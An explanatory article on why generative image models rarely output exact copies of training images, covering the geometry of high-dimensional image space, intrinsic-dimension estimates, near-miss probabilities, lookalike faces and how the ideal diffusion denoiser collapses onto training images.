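# Memorisation and the curse of dimensionality in generative image models: why exact copies of training images are improbable, and what it takes to check

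## Images as points in a space, how generators draw from it, and what counts as a copy

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of images. Many of the best-known generators, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, turn a line of text into a picture. Researchers call it memorisation when a generator retains a particular training picture well enough to reproduce it. The curse of dimensionality is an older term from mathematics and statistics for the difficulties that volume, distance and the need for data cause as the number of dimensions grows. The space of possible images is so large that nobody should expect a generator to produce one particular photograph by accident, yet generators do sometimes output a nearly unchanged photograph from their training data.

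### An image as a point

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image 512 pixels wide and 512 high therefore consists of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers, a count called its pixel dimension. At 8 bits per number, the uncompressed image takes up 6,291,456 bits.

Listed in a fixed order, the numbers that make up an image work like coordinates. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, 786,432 numbers locate a point in a space with 786,432 axes. Every possible image of that size is a point in this space, including every photograph anyone could take and far more images that look like television static. Two images are close together when their numbers differ little, pixel by pixel, which is not always the same as looking alike.

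A generator is more likely to draw some points in this space than others. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the training images as a finite sample from an unknown probability distribution, and the generator as a neural network that defines its own distribution. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its distribution close to the unknown one, and generating an image means drawing one point from the network's distribution. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation and copyright, uses cats as an example, treating each cat picture in the training set as one draw from a hypothetical space of possible cat pictures. Memorisation is possible because training has access only to the pictures in the training set, not to the whole space.

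### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, learn their distribution by a roundabout route: they learn to clean up noisy images. The recipe is short, and Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set it out in a few lines. Take a training image x and a list ε of random numbers of the same length. Pick a noise level at random and mix the two:

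x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a sets the noise level, from pure noise at a = 0 to a clean image at a = 1. The network receives x′ and the noise level and estimates ε. The error is the squared difference between this estimate and the true ε, and training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce it across the whole collection.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, give 25 to 1,000 passes as the usual range. A single large step would produce a blur, because the estimate with the smallest squared error from pure noise corresponds to an average of all the images that could result. With small steps, the coarse shapes form before the fine detail.

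Most of the theory describes the same procedure in terms of the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. At any noisy image, the score points in the direction in which the image becomes more probable most quickly. Reversing the sign of the network's noise estimate and dividing by √(1 − a) gives an estimate of the score, so a network that has learned to denoise has also learned which way to move. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes generation as starting from simple noise and following the learned score back toward the data. Whether the path ends at a training image or at something new depends on what score the network has learned.

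The prompt and the seed steer the path. The prompt is the user's text, which a separate language network turns into numbers that the denoiser receives at every step. Many programs also run the denoiser a second time without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two results, which makes the picture match the prompt more closely. The seed is a number that fixes the random noise. The same prompt, seed and settings produce the same picture, while a new seed usually produces a different one. When many seeds led to almost the same picture, Nasr and colleagues treated this as a warning sign of memorisation.

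Other kinds of generator also draw from a learned distribution. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass, with a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the second network classifies its pictures as real. A diffusion model is instead trained directly to rebuild training images from noisy versions of them, and Carlini (2025) suggests in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that this difference may be why diffusion models are more prone to output their training data. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece. It computes a probability for each piece given all the pieces before it, so the probability of a complete image is the product of these probabilities. Generating pieces one after another is slow, and Rombach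 and colleagues note that it limits such models to low resolutions unless they work on a compressed image.

### The smaller latent image

Diffusion models often work on a compressed image too. Rombach and colleagues point out that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody can see, so a network that processes all of them wastes a great deal of computation. They first train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and the decoder expands it again. The diffusion process adds and removes noise only in the latent image, and the decoder runs once, at the end.

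According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed the model, the encoder in the first generation of Stable Diffusion divides an image's height and width by 8 and keeps four numbers at each position. A 512 by 512 image becomes a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as the image has pixel values.

The compression loses information, so even a model that had stored the latent version of a training photograph perfectly would decode it into a slightly different picture. Stability AI measured this loss by passing images through the encoder and straight back out of the decoder. Its *Improved Autoencoders* reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.0 decibels on a sample of attractive web images of the sort Stable Diffusion trained on, and 23.4 on a standard set of everyday photographs. These figures correspond to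 typical errors of about 5 and 7 percent of the full range of pixel values, or roughly 13 and 17 steps out of 255. Retraining the decoder raised the 26.0 figure only to 27.3.

Counting the possible images gives the same result. If each of the 16,384 latent numbers takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^524,288 different latent images, so the decoder can output at most that many distinct pictures. There are 2^6,291,456 possible 512 by 512 images, so the decoder can produce only a vanishingly small fraction of them, whatever the model has learned. The measured errors make it very likely that a given photograph is among the images the decoder cannot produce, but the count alone does not prove this, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce realistic pictures.

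### Four degrees of copying

An exact copy is a generated image whose pixel values all equal those of a real image. If a generator reproduced a training photograph with one of its 786,432 values off by a single step, the result would not be an exact copy. Part of Stable Diffusion's training data consisted of pictures at least 1,024 pixels on each side, which the model processed at 512 by 512, so an exact copy of one of these could only match the reduced version. Researchers who study text can look for verbatim passages, but Nasr and colleagues dropped that definition for images as unsuitable. Carlini, one of Nasr's co-authors, writes that a pixel-for-pixel reproduction is almost certainly not going to happen.

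A near copy differs from a training image only by small changes, such as compression, cropping or a slight shift in colour. The standard example is a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which was in Stable Diffusion's training set with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". When Nasr and colleagues prompted the model with only her name, it produced the same photograph, slightly grainier and shifted. The typical difference per value was about 3 percent of the range. The autoencoder alone loses at least that much on average (though Stability AI measured the loss on smaller images), so this copy may be about as close as the design allows.

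A partial copy repeats some of a training image and lets the rest vary. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, call this local memorisation, as opposed to global memorisation, which reproduces the whole picture. In their example, Stable Diffusion repeated the copied content across six different seeds but changed the colour of the wall. Earlier researchers called this "reconstructive memory" or "template verbatims". Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* that the model in such cases is free to vary the colour or texture but has too little freedom in the layout, style or content.

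Pixel distance misses partial copies, because a half-copied picture can be almost as far from its original as a new picture is from its nearest training images. Suppose half of a generated picture matches a training image perfectly, and the other half is a wall whose colour has shifted by 40 percent of the range in every channel. The root-mean-square distance between the two pictures is √(0.5 × 0.4²), or about 0.28. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable but new portrait, and its nearest training images were all at distances above 0.3.

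The Obama portrait is an example of the last degree, resemblance. Another is an image of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, which a user made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Cooper and Grimmelmann use this image to show where memorisation stops, because anyone would recognise the character but no training image shows that scene. They concede in a footnote, however, that the helmet could be a near-exact copy of one in a training image, and that researchers would not normally notice because they compare whole pictures.

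Published labels do not always match these distinctions. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) uses a test set of 1,200 image pairs, with about 25 labelled "retrieve/exact", about 200 labelled style copies and about 1,000 labelled non-copies. "Exact" there means near-duplicate content and layout, so those 25 or so pairs are near copies. The researchers chose the proportions by hand, so they do not measure how often models copy. The set contains few near-duplicates because they are rare and hard to elicit from modern models.

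### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

In public arguments about copying, people often confuse what a model contains with what a user gets out of it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles its language models had repeated, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions to clarify such disputes, and the definitions apply to images as well as text.

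A model has memorised a training image, in their sense, if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific image. Memorisation is a property the model acquires in training, and it remains even if nobody ever enters the right prompt. Regurgitation occurs when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. If the user was trying to get the copy, it is also extraction. For example, if someone types a celebrity's name hoping for a new portrait and receives an old press photograph, the model has regurgitated the photograph. If a researcher types the same name because she expects that photograph, she has extracted it, though the model and the output may be the same as in the first case.

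Memorisation is hard to observe directly, so researchers mostly measure it by trying to extract training images from the model. They therefore count a training image as memorised only if they can get the model to produce a near copy of it, and they miss any memorised image for which nobody has found a working prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann loosely compare this to Google Books, which stores complete scans but permanently withholds some pages from readers.

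The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea of blaming the model, writing that with precise enough instructions about where to measure, one could read a newspaper article off a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions would then contain the article. Similarly, a program that merely echoes its prompt can output anything, but it has memorised nothing. Their reply seems right, and an example shows how little of an image the prompt may contain. "Ann Graham Lotz" is 15 characters, or 120 bits of plain text, and picking the best of 500 seeds adds only about 9 bits. The resulting image was 6.3 million bits and matched one particular photograph, so the rest of the information must have been in the model.

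### Two claims to test

People who want to reassure the public about image generators can claim that a generator is very unlikely to reproduce any given real image. They can also claim that whoever holds the training set can check each output against it, though this takes resources.

How improbable a copy is depends on what counts as a copy. An exact copy is a single point in the space, and a near copy lies in a small region around that point. A partial copy leaves many of the coordinates free, and resemblance covers an enormous region, often one that the prompt describes. High dimension is a strong argument that exact copies are improbable, a weaker one for near copies, and hardly one at all for resemblance. The probability also depends on the distribution the image is drawn from. A blind draw from all possible pixel values doesn't favour training images, but a draw from a trained model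 may. A match that is too improbable to be chance is therefore evidence of memorisation. Carlini says of the Lotz portrait that it "can't be due to chance", and concludes that the model must have stored it.

Checking for copies is possible in principle, but it can take a great deal of computation. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention systems that compare outputs with a database of copyrighted works before showing them to the user. CompVis observed some memorisation of images that appeared more than once in Stable Diffusion's training data, and pointed users to a searchable index of that data. When Nasr and colleagues looked for near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images, comparing every pair pixel by pixel was computationally out of reach, so they used a summary of 512 numbers per image instead. Checking one new picture against the collection is far less work, but a live service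 would have to do it for every picture it makes, and comparing pixels alone would still miss the repainted wall.

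## Why a random draw almost never lands on a given photograph, and why faces are an exception

Suppose a generator has memorised a photograph so well that each of the 786,432 values in its output has a 99 percent chance of being exactly right, independently of the others. The chance that every value is right is 0.99^786,432, or about 10^−3,433. A program that picked every value at random would have a far smaller chance, about 10^−1,893,917, but in practice neither would ever produce an exact copy. For the generator to have an even chance of producing one, each value's chance of being wrong could be no more than about 1 in 1.1 million.

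Treating the values as independent understates the chance of an exact copy, because errors in neighbouring pixels tend to go together. For example, a patch of sky may come out slightly too dark as a whole. Suppose instead that the image consists of 16,384 independent blocks, one for each number in Stable Diffusion's latent image, and that each block has a 99 percent chance of being entirely right. The chance of an exact copy is still only about 3 × 10^−72. The 99 percent figure is also generous. If the errors follow a bell curve with the typical size of 13 steps that Stability AI measured for the autoencoder alone, only about 3 values in 100 come out exactly right. A blank white picture might be an exception, since programs reduce any value above 255 to 255, but few photographs are blank. A check for exact equality alone would therefore pass a model that had memorised thousands of photographs.

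### The chance of a near miss

A near copy is more likely than an exact one, and how much more likely depends on how the model's images are distributed over the space. In the simplest case, an image has d coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a generated image and a training image are both drawn this way, their difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance between them averages 2d and the typical distance is √(2d).

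Count it as a near miss if the two points lie within half the typical distance of each other. Halving a distance quarters its square. If Q is half the squared distance, then Q is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians with mean d, and a near miss happens when Q ≤ d/4. For any positive number s,

P(Q ≤ d/4) ≤ e^(sd/4) × E[e^(−sQ)] = e^(sd/4) × (1 + 2s)^(−d/2)

The inequality holds because e^(s(d/4 − Q)) is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Q ≤ d/4, so its average is at least the probability of a near miss. The right-hand side is smallest at s = 3/2, where it equals exp(−0.318 d). The true probability is somewhat lower than this upper limit. For d = 10, the limit is 0.04 and the exact value is 0.009.

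Half the typical distance is a loose standard for a near copy. The copied portrait of Ann Graham Lotz differed from its original by about 3 percent of the pixel range, while the new portrait of Barack Obama had no training image within 30 percent. A near copy should therefore lie within about a tenth of the ordinary distance between images. Replacing the half with a tenth in the same derivation gives exp(−1.81 d).

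| Dimension d | Chance of landing within half the typical distance, at most | Chance of landing within a tenth of it, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.4 × 10^−8 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10^−14 | 3 × 10^−79 |
| 1,000 | 10^−138 | 10^−785 |

These are the chances for a single pair of images. If the training set holds a billion images, the chance that a generated image lands near any of them is at most a billion times larger. If people then generate a billion images, there are 10^18 pairs. With 1,000 dimensions, the expected number of pairs within half the typical distance is still below 10^−119. With 100 dimensions, up to 15,000 of the billion generated images would fall that close to some training image by chance. With 10 dimensions, a single generated image could have as many as 40 million training images that close.

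The formula also gives the number of dimensions needed to make chance matches unlikely. For 10^18 pairs, the expected number of loose near misses drops below one at about 130 dimensions. For matches within a tenth of the typical distance, about 23 dimensions are enough.

### Why distances bunch together

The near-miss probability falls so fast because distances between random points become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. Under the Gaussian model, the distance between two points typically varies by about 22 percent around its average in 10 dimensions, 7 percent in 100 and 2 percent in 1,000. A point at half the typical distance is unusual in 10 dimensions and practically impossible in 1,000.

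*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) proves a version of this that doesn't need the bell curve, only independent coordinates with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. As the number of coordinates grows, every point lies at nearly the same distance from the centre, on a thin shell, and the directions to any two points are nearly at right angles. Any three points therefore form an almost equilateral triangle. The nearest image in a collection is hardly nearer than the rest, which also makes it hard to search for.

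Real photographs depart from this account because some have much more contrast than others. Huang and colleagues show that when each point has its own amplitude S, the squared distance between points i and j, divided by the number of dimensions, approaches S_i² + S_j². Points with low amplitude are therefore closer to all the others, so a low-contrast photograph of a foggy field is more likely than one of a busy street to have a close neighbour in the training set by accident.

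### The dimension that counts

The calculation requires coordinates that vary independently, and pixels don't, so d can't simply be the pixel dimension. If it were, the probability of even a loose near miss for a 512 by 512 image would be below 10^−108,000. For example, a fixed camera might photograph a toy clock in constant light, with only the two hands moving, each independently of the other. Each image has 786,432 values, but two numbers, one for each hand, describe it completely. The images lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the pixel space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its number of dimensions is the intrinsic dimension of the images. Enlarging the photographs would increase the pixel dimension but leave the intrinsic dimension at two.

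Experiments provide good evidence that the intrinsic dimension also governs how hard images are to learn. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a GAN to make pictures of two dog breeds and controlled how many of the GAN's input numbers could vary. They trained networks to tell the breeds apart, and the networks needed more training pictures to reach the same accuracy when more inputs could vary. Resizing the pictures, from 16 pixels a side up to 256, made little difference.

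The same seems to hold for diffusion models. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic images of intrinsic dimension 10 and 100, all shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. With 1,000 to 10,000 training images, the models trained on 10-dimensional images produced output statistically closer to real data. In theory, if the data have no special structure, the number of training images a diffusion model needs for an error of ε grows like ε^(−n), where n is the pixel dimension. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number grows only in proportion to the intrinsic dimension if the data lie on several flat subspaces at right angles to one another. Real images don't meet this condition exactly, but the result helps to explain how the models can learn at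 all.

### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can directly count the independent ways in which photographs vary, so researchers infer the number from the geometry of image collections. The traditional method uses distances between near neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of images within a radius r of a given image grows like r^d, so when d is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more neighbours. The simplest estimate of d is 1 / ln(T₂/T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest images. The estimate is about 34 if the second-nearest image is 3 percent farther away than the nearest, and about 1.4 if it is twice as far away.

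Pope and colleagues used a version with up to 20 neighbours and combined the results over many images. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs with 150,528 values each, they estimated 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on the number of neighbours. They also tested the method on GAN pictures of basenji dogs in which only 10 of the 128 input numbers could vary, and the estimates settled near the expected 10.

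But that test only went up to a low dimension, and the method is inaccurate at higher ones. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, constructed image sets with a known dimension of 100, and the neighbour method returned 34 to 40. At that dimension, the nearest images are too far away for the method to measure the local shape of the surface. ImageNet's true dimension could therefore be 100 or more, even though the estimate is about 40.

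Stanczuk and colleagues proposed using the score that a diffusion model learns. If a little noise pushes an image off the surface of realistic images, the score points back at right angles to the surface. They add noise to the same image many times, collect the resulting scores and count how many independent directions they contain. Moving the image in any of these directions makes it stop looking real, so subtracting their number from the pixel dimension gives the intrinsic dimension. On the test images with 100 dimensions, the method returned 98 and 100. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, it returned between 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the neighbour method gives 13 or 14 for the whole collection. To check this, they trained autoencoders that compressed the digits to different numbers of values. The reconstructions kept improving quickly well past 14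 values, and the gains became small near 152.

The method needs far too many scores to work on large images. In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) introduced one that needs less computation. It measures how fast the probability density at an image changes as noise blurs the distribution. The fewer dimensions the surface has, the faster the density there falls as the noise spreads it into the surrounding space. The method took about 0.2 seconds per image in Stable Diffusion's latent space. But the estimates depended strongly on the type of network, so for large photographs they trusted the ranking more than the numbers. Plain images had the lowest estimates and busy ones the highest, which suggests that chance matches are most likely among plain images.

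Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* that the error in denoising is an estimate of the surface's dimension. Noise that moves an image along the surface produces another plausible image, so even a perfect network can't detect it. Each dimension of the surface therefore adds 1 to the expected squared error, while noise at right angles to the surface adds almost nothing. They tested this on cat pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. The pictures appeared to vary in most of the 16,384 dimensions of the latent space at low noise, but the estimate was 0 at high noise.

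| Images | What the method measures | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | distances to neighbours | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST digits | directions of the score | 66–152, depending on the digit | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| MNIST digits | change in density under noise | about 130 on average | Kamkari and colleagues |
| CelebA, photographs of celebrities | distances to neighbours | 9–26 | Pope and colleagues |
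| ImageNet, all classes | distances to neighbours | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet, koalas and butterflies | distances to and angles between neighbours | 21–59 | Huang and colleagues |
| Generated cats | denoising error | from 0 to most of 16,384, depending on the noise | Yeats and colleagues |

Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the methods. In simulated data with 70 true dimensions, Huang and colleagues found that differences in amplitude alone could lower one estimate to 23. When they evened out the contrast of the koala photographs, one estimate rose from 25 to 72 and another from 45 to 70.

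The intrinsic dimension also depends on how closely one looks. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a thin doughnut, whose surface is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional circle from far away. Similarly, every hair of a cat can vary separately at a fine scale, while only the pose, colours and background remain at a coarse scale. The finest scale may also pick up random grain, which adds dimensions that a viewer wouldn't notice. The right dimension for the near-miss calculation is the number of ways in which images vary by more than the tolerance, so a stricter definition of a copy means counting more dimensions.

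The dispute over the number of dimensions matters little for near copies. Even with 26 dimensions, the lowest neighbour-based estimate for ImageNet as a whole, the expected number of matches within a tenth of the typical distance among 10^18 pairs is at most 0.004. The dispute matters a great deal for loose matches. With 26 dimensions, a single generated image could have up to 250,000 of a billion training images within half the typical distance, whereas with 1,000 dimensions it would have none.

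### The assumption of a smooth model

This argument assumes that the model has learned a smooth distribution, meaning one that spreads probability over the whole surface of realistic images without concentrating extra probability on the training images. The chance of hitting a small region shrinks as fast as the region's volume only if this assumption holds. If a model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a single training photograph, that photograph appears about once in a thousand draws, however many dimensions the space has.

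Lumps of this kind can occur, since the ideal solution of the training problem consists entirely of them. In the geometric terms of Ross and colleagues, the surface the model has learned has dimension 0 at a perfectly memorised image. With d = 0, the formula gives exp(0) = 1, so high dimension no longer offers any protection. This protection can also be lost gradually. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on smaller and smaller parts of several image collections, and the estimated dimension fell towards zero as the number of images dropped from about 10,000 to 1,000 and below.

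A prompt can also lower the dimension, even in a model without lumps. Ross and colleagues prove that adding a condition can never raise the intrinsic dimension, and a specific prompt can reduce it drastically. Their example is the title of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, which leaves very little for the model to vary. A user who types that title draws from a much smaller space than that of all pictures, so the figure for a whole image collection badly overstates the protection against copying.

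The Gaussian model also understates the chance of a match because it treats all directions alike. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness and layout and much less in fine texture, so a few directions account for most of the distance between them. This makes the effective d lower than the number of directions, which could change the figures for loose matches considerably. The result for near copies can tolerate more error, because its threshold is only about 23 dimensions.

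### How far away the nearest image is

The same geometry also shows how close the nearest of N images will be. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, begin with a rough argument. If N points are scattered evenly in a D-dimensional region of volume 1, and the region is divided into N equal cells, each cell holds about one point. Each cell has a volume of 1/N, so its width is (1/N)^(1/D), which is roughly the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour.

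For a billion points, this comes to 0.13 in 10 dimensions, 0.81 in 100 and 0.98 in 1,000. Adding points shortens the distance very little in high dimensions, because halving it takes 2^D times as many points. That is about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and 10^30 times as many in 100.

Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti call their rough formula "extremely crude", and its results are not distances as they stand. The exact mean distance to the nearest neighbour is

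[Γ(D/2 + 1)]^(1/D) / √π × Γ(1 + 1/D) × Γ(N) / Γ(N + 1/D)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first part, up to and including the division by √π, is the radius of a ball of volume 1. The rough formula drops it, although it depends on D: it is 0.91 in 10 dimensions, 2.5 in 100 and 7.7 in 1,000. The rough formula is still useful as a fraction of that radius, where it is accurate to within about 5 percent in 10 dimensions and much better in higher ones. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so a fraction of 0.98 means that the nearest of a billion points is almost as far from the centre as a typical one.

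### Faces

In a space with few dimensions the law has the opposite consequence, and human faces may occupy such a space. Suchow and Gürkan (2023), in *Coincidental Generation*, argue that every synthetic portrait will resemble some real person. They define coincidental generation as an unintended match in which a model's output is similar enough to be mistaken for something that exists but was not in the training data. Memorisation plays no part, so removing lumps from the model would not prevent such matches.

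Suchow and Gürkan's argument concerns faces as people perceive them rather than the pixels of a photograph. They cite earlier estimates that human face perception has only about 7 to 12 dimensions. These numbers are plausible. For example, *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) includes a face-recognition representation with an intrinsic dimension of 10. Suchow and Gürkan also note that people often run into strangers who look like someone they know. But in a high-dimensional space, the closest lookalike would be hardly more similar than anyone else.

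Suchow and Gürkan then apply the nearest-neighbour law. About 7.8 billion people are alive, roughly 100 billion have ever lived, and if the present is not a special moment in human history, about as many are still to come. With 200 billion faces, the rough formula gives a distance of 0.02 in 7 dimensions and 0.11 in 12. Their full formula misprints Γ(D/2 + 1) as Γ(D/2) + 1, which would make the distances about 14 percent too short, but they use the rough formula. The last step is to multiply the distance by viewers' ability to tell faces apart and compare the result with a threshold for confusion. They give no value for that ability or for the threshold, so the law shows that the nearest real face is close, but not that it is close enough to be mistaken for the portrait.

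The conclusion is very sensitive to the number of dimensions, for which published estimates range from 7 to 12. Suppose faces follow the Gaussian model from the near-miss calculation, and two faces are confusable when they lie within a tenth of the typical distance, an arbitrary standard. In 7 dimensions, a synthetic face would then have, on average, about 5,000 lookalikes among people now alive. In 10 dimensions it would have about 20, and in 12 only 0.5.

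The assumption that faces are spread evenly is the weakest part of the argument. Faces cluster around an average, so ordinary faces have many close neighbours and unusual ones have few. In the 10-dimensional Gaussian example, a face at the typical distance from the average has about 4 living lookalikes, while the expected number for the most unusual 5 percent of faces is below 0.1. A generator that mostly produces ordinary faces will often produce a real person's likeness, but the claim that every generated face resembles a real person is too strong.

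Restricting the count to people now alive, instead of including future people, makes the nearest distance only 1.3 to 1.6 times longer. The restriction matters near the top of the range, where the average number of lookalikes in 12 dimensions falls from about 12 to 0.5. The argument should still be judged on living people alone, because the practical worry is about privacy and the misuse of a person's likeness, and people not yet born have no likeness to misuse.

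Suchow and Gürkan also gave 1,000 synthetic portraits to a commercial face-recognition system that can identify about 8 million celebrities. The system matched 144 of the portraits to a celebrity with a confidence above 50 percent. (They report a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but for 144 out of 1,000 it should be about 1.1.) When they then gave the system a real photograph of each matched celebrity, the real photograph received a higher confidence score than the synthetic portrait in 85 percent of the pairs. The synthetic portrait scored higher in the other 15 percent, or about 2.1 percent of all the portraits.

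This would be strong support if celebrities were a random sample of humanity, but they are not. If they were, a match rate of 2.1 percent would mean about 20 matches per portrait among living people, because the world has almost a thousand times as many people as the system has celebrities. The theory is also about what people confuse, whereas a machine judged the matches in this test, and Suchow and Gürkan report no check of whether human viewers agreed with any of the 144 matches. Nor do they report how often the system mistakes real photographs of unknown people for celebrities. If it does so just as often, the matches reflect the system more than they reflect synthetic faces. Suchow and Gürkan also didn't establish that the matched celebrities were absent from the generator's training data, as their definition requires, so some of the matches could be memorised faces.

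Even with these gaps, the weaker claim that many synthetic portraits will look like some living person is convincing. It doesn't follow that they are copies of photographs. The 7 to 12 dimensions describe only who somebody seems to be, and a near copy would also have to match the photograph's pose, lighting, clothes, hair and background.

Comparing the output with the training set wouldn't reveal most such lookalikes. Flickr-Faces-HQ, a widely used training set for portrait generators, contains 70,000 images. By the rough law in 10 dimensions, the nearest of those faces is about three times as far from the output as the nearest of 7.8 billion living people, so the closest double is almost certainly somebody outside the collection. Suchow and Gürkan note that logo generators can compare each proposal with a database of existing logos, but they see no acceptable equivalent for faces, because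 it would require a database of everybody's face.

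## Why the ideal solution of the training problem is the training set

A diffusion model that solved its training task perfectly would output only training images. High dimension contributes to this because the large distances between images, which make an accidental match improbable, also make the training images easy to tell apart through heavy noise. A perfect model's output therefore settles on one of them very early in generation.

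### What the training loss favours

Let x₁ to xₙ be the training images, each a list of d numbers. At a given noise level, training minimises the average squared error of the network's noise estimate ε̂. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, write this loss in terms of the score, and in terms of the noise it is equivalent to

L = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖ε̂(√a · xᵢ + √(1 − a) · ε) − ε‖²

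where E is the average over the random noise ε. The sum runs over the training images and nothing else, so the noisy images that the network receives follow the distribution

P(x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2π(1 − a))^(−d/2) × exp(−‖x′ − √a · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a)))

This is a sum of n Gaussians, each centred on a training image shrunk by the factor √a. The Gaussians merge under heavy noise but form n separate spikes under light noise.

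Any of the training images could have given rise to a particular noisy image x′, but some are likelier origins than others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x′ came from image i is

wᵢ = exp(−‖x′ − √a · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a))) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x′ − √a · xⱼ‖² / (2(1 − a)))

The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The ideal denoiser therefore returns Σ wᵢxᵢ, a weighted average of training images. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, give this formula and the score that follows from it:

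score(x′) = (√a · Σ wᵢxᵢ − x′) / (1 − a)

This is the empirical score. It contains no neural network and no unknown quantity, so anyone who holds the training set can compute it.

As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on one image. If the squared distance from x′ to one shrunken training image is smaller by D than the squared distance to another, the ratio of their weights is exp(D / (2(1 − a))), which grows without limit as 1 − a approaches zero, however small D is. The denoiser then returns a single training image, and the remaining steps lead to it. In a model that works directly on pixels, rounding the result to whole numbers would give an exact copy. In Stable Diffusion, the steps would end at the latent version of a training image, which the decoder would turn into a near copy.

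### Three training images, worked by hand

Suppose each image is a single number, and the training set is −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Generation starts from the noise value 0.5. At each step the program computes the weights and the denoised estimate, works out the noise that the estimate implies, and mixes the estimate with a smaller share of that noise. This version adds no fresh randomness.

| Signal share a | Noisy value | Weight on −1.4 | Weight on 0.4 | Weight on 1.0 | Denoised estimate |
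|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.562 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.00 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

In the middle row, where a = 0.5, multiplying the training values by √0.5 gives −0.99, 0.28 and 0.71. Their squared distances from 0.455 are 2.09, 0.030 and 0.064. Since 2(1 − a) is 1, the weights are proportional to e^(−2.09), e^(−0.030) and e^(−0.064), or 0.12, 0.97 and 0.94. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.06, 0.48 and 0.46.

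The estimate starts at the average of the training set. It then moves to a blend of the two neighbouring images and is still a blend, at 0.62, when 90 percent of the variance is signal. It reaches 0.4 only in the last steps. A start at 1.5 ends at 1.0 instead, and a start at −1 ends at −1.4, so the starting noise determines only which training image comes out.

### Three stages of generation

With many images in many dimensions, the same sequence becomes a series of fairly sharp transitions. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated when these transitions happen, using methods that physicists developed for magnets and glasses. They assume the model has learned the empirical score exactly. Their time variable t is related to the signal share a by a = e^(−2t), so generation starts at a large t and ends at t = 0.

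In the first stage the picture moves almost at random and could still become anything. At the speciation time it settles into a broad class, such as pandas or seashores. In the second stage it acquires the features of that class without being tied to a particular training image. At the collapse time it becomes tied to one training image, and in the third stage it returns to that image.

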